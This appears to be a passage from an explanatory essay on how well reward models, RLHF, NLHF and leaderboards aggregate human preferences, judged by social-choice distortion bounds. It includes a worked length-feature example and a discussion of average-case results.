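Reward models with shared parameters can violate even unanimity, which requires x to get a higher reward than y if every annotator prefers x. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and others proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for reward models that are linear in fixed features of a response. The result covers the usual logistic loss and a broad class of alternatives. Hollender and Kraiczy extended it to richer reward models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment Under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

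A reward model with only one feature, length, is enough to show how this happens. Suppose all users have the same utilities, and β is 5:

| Response length | Utility to every user |
|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.02 |
| 200 words | 1 |
| 1,000 words | 0 |

If developers compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward falls by about 0.11 for every extra 100 words. The 200-word response nearly always beats the 1,000-word one, and the model can fit that result only by penalizing length. Because those two responses differ by 800 words, that pair affects the fit far more than the pair that differs by 100. The 100-word response therefore gets the highest reward, although everyone prefers the 200-word one.

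With no KL limit, RLHF would produce only the 100-word response and lose a factor of 50 in welfare. The loss would grow without limit if the short response were worth still less. For freely adjustable scores, the bound is about 5 at this β, and with identical users those scores would fit every win rate, so no welfare would be lost. The bounds built on Borda therefore don't apply to restricted reward models, even when users agree completely. A real reward model has far more than one feature, so this example doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

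NLHF doesn't need a single score per response, but for a language model it too must predict the win rates of pairs that nobody has compared. Its guarantee for imperfect data assumes an error bound that holds for every pair, which is hard to meet when the possible responses are endless. A method that loses at most a factor of 5 on each prompt also loses at most a factor of 5 on average, so having many prompts isn't a difficulty in itself. The difficulty is predicting preferences on new prompts from those in the data, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how to extend their model to this problem.

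The results must also generalize from annotators to users. InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 contractors, but the model served the public. Suppose that 10% of users belong to groups with no annotators and the rest resemble the annotators. If the best permitted policy gives users an average utility of V, NLHF guarantees them an average of only (V − 0.1)/(L/ℓ_β). At β = 5 and V = 0.5, the guarantee falls from 0.197 to 0.158. If V is 0.1 or less, NLHF guarantees users nothing.

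### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena fit the theory better than training does, because each language model on the list has its own score. Gölz and colleagues also treat each vote as coming from a random user with a random prompt, so the theory covers the whole mix of prompts. RLHF's bounds then apply to the top-ranked model, although the upper bound requires independently drawn pairs, which Chatbot Arena did not use when Gölz and colleagues wrote in 2025. The lower bound describes an extreme case in which the top model is almost worthless to nearly everyone. If every listed model is worth at least 0.5 to every user, the guarantee for independent pairs at β = 10 improves from a factor of 10 to 1.67. Gölz and colleagues suggest studying whether maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule would rank models more reliably.

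### Typical populations

Average-case analysis doesn't automatically give smaller losses. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) draw each voter's value for each option independently from one distribution and assume that voters rank the options without error. They define average distortion as the expected welfare of the best option divided by the expected welfare of the winner. For the least favourable distribution, average distortion grows in proportion to the number of options m under every voting rule, so choosing at random is about as good as any other rule.

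The distribution behind this result is unusual. With n voters and m options, each value is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, so on average one voter cares about one option and everyone else is indifferent. Voters break ties at random, which hides the only real preference among random rankings. With 100 options and about 2,800 voters, the best option has an expected total value of at least 0.63, while any rule's winner has at most 0.04. The ratio is at least 16, but almost every voter values all the options at 0 and so loses nothing whichever option wins. Caragiannis and Fehrs show that when values are either 0 or 1, asking each voter for their value of a single option keeps average distortion below a constant.

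If values are instead uniform between 0 and 1, picking an option at random loses at most a factor of 2, and far less with many voters. With 1,000 voters and 100 options, the best option averages about 0.52 and a random one 0.50, a loss of about 5%. This result is a poor guide to language models, because independent random values make all options nearly equal. Real responses differ in ways that most users notice, such as whether they are correct. This agreement makes good responses easier to identify, but it also means that a bad choice loses more than 5%.

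Measurements on real preferences would be more informative, but few exist. Brodkey and colleagues ran experiments on people's ratings of four coffees, in which NLHF lost a factor of about 1.3 for the group of people it served worst, even though choices were exact and no finite bound applied. But a tight KL limit restricted how badly any method could do, and four coffees are far fewer options than a language model has. No one seems to have published a measurement of distortion in a trained language model.

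A developer could estimate a minimum for the loss by asking a sample of users to rate responses from the trained model and from another model that is no farther from the reference policy. If the trained model's ratings averaged 0.5 and the other's averaged 0.6, training would have lost a factor of at least 1.2. Showing that the loss is small would be harder, because the developer would have to compare the trained model with the best permitted policy, which nobody knows. In both cases the ratio would depend on what the raters took zero to mean.
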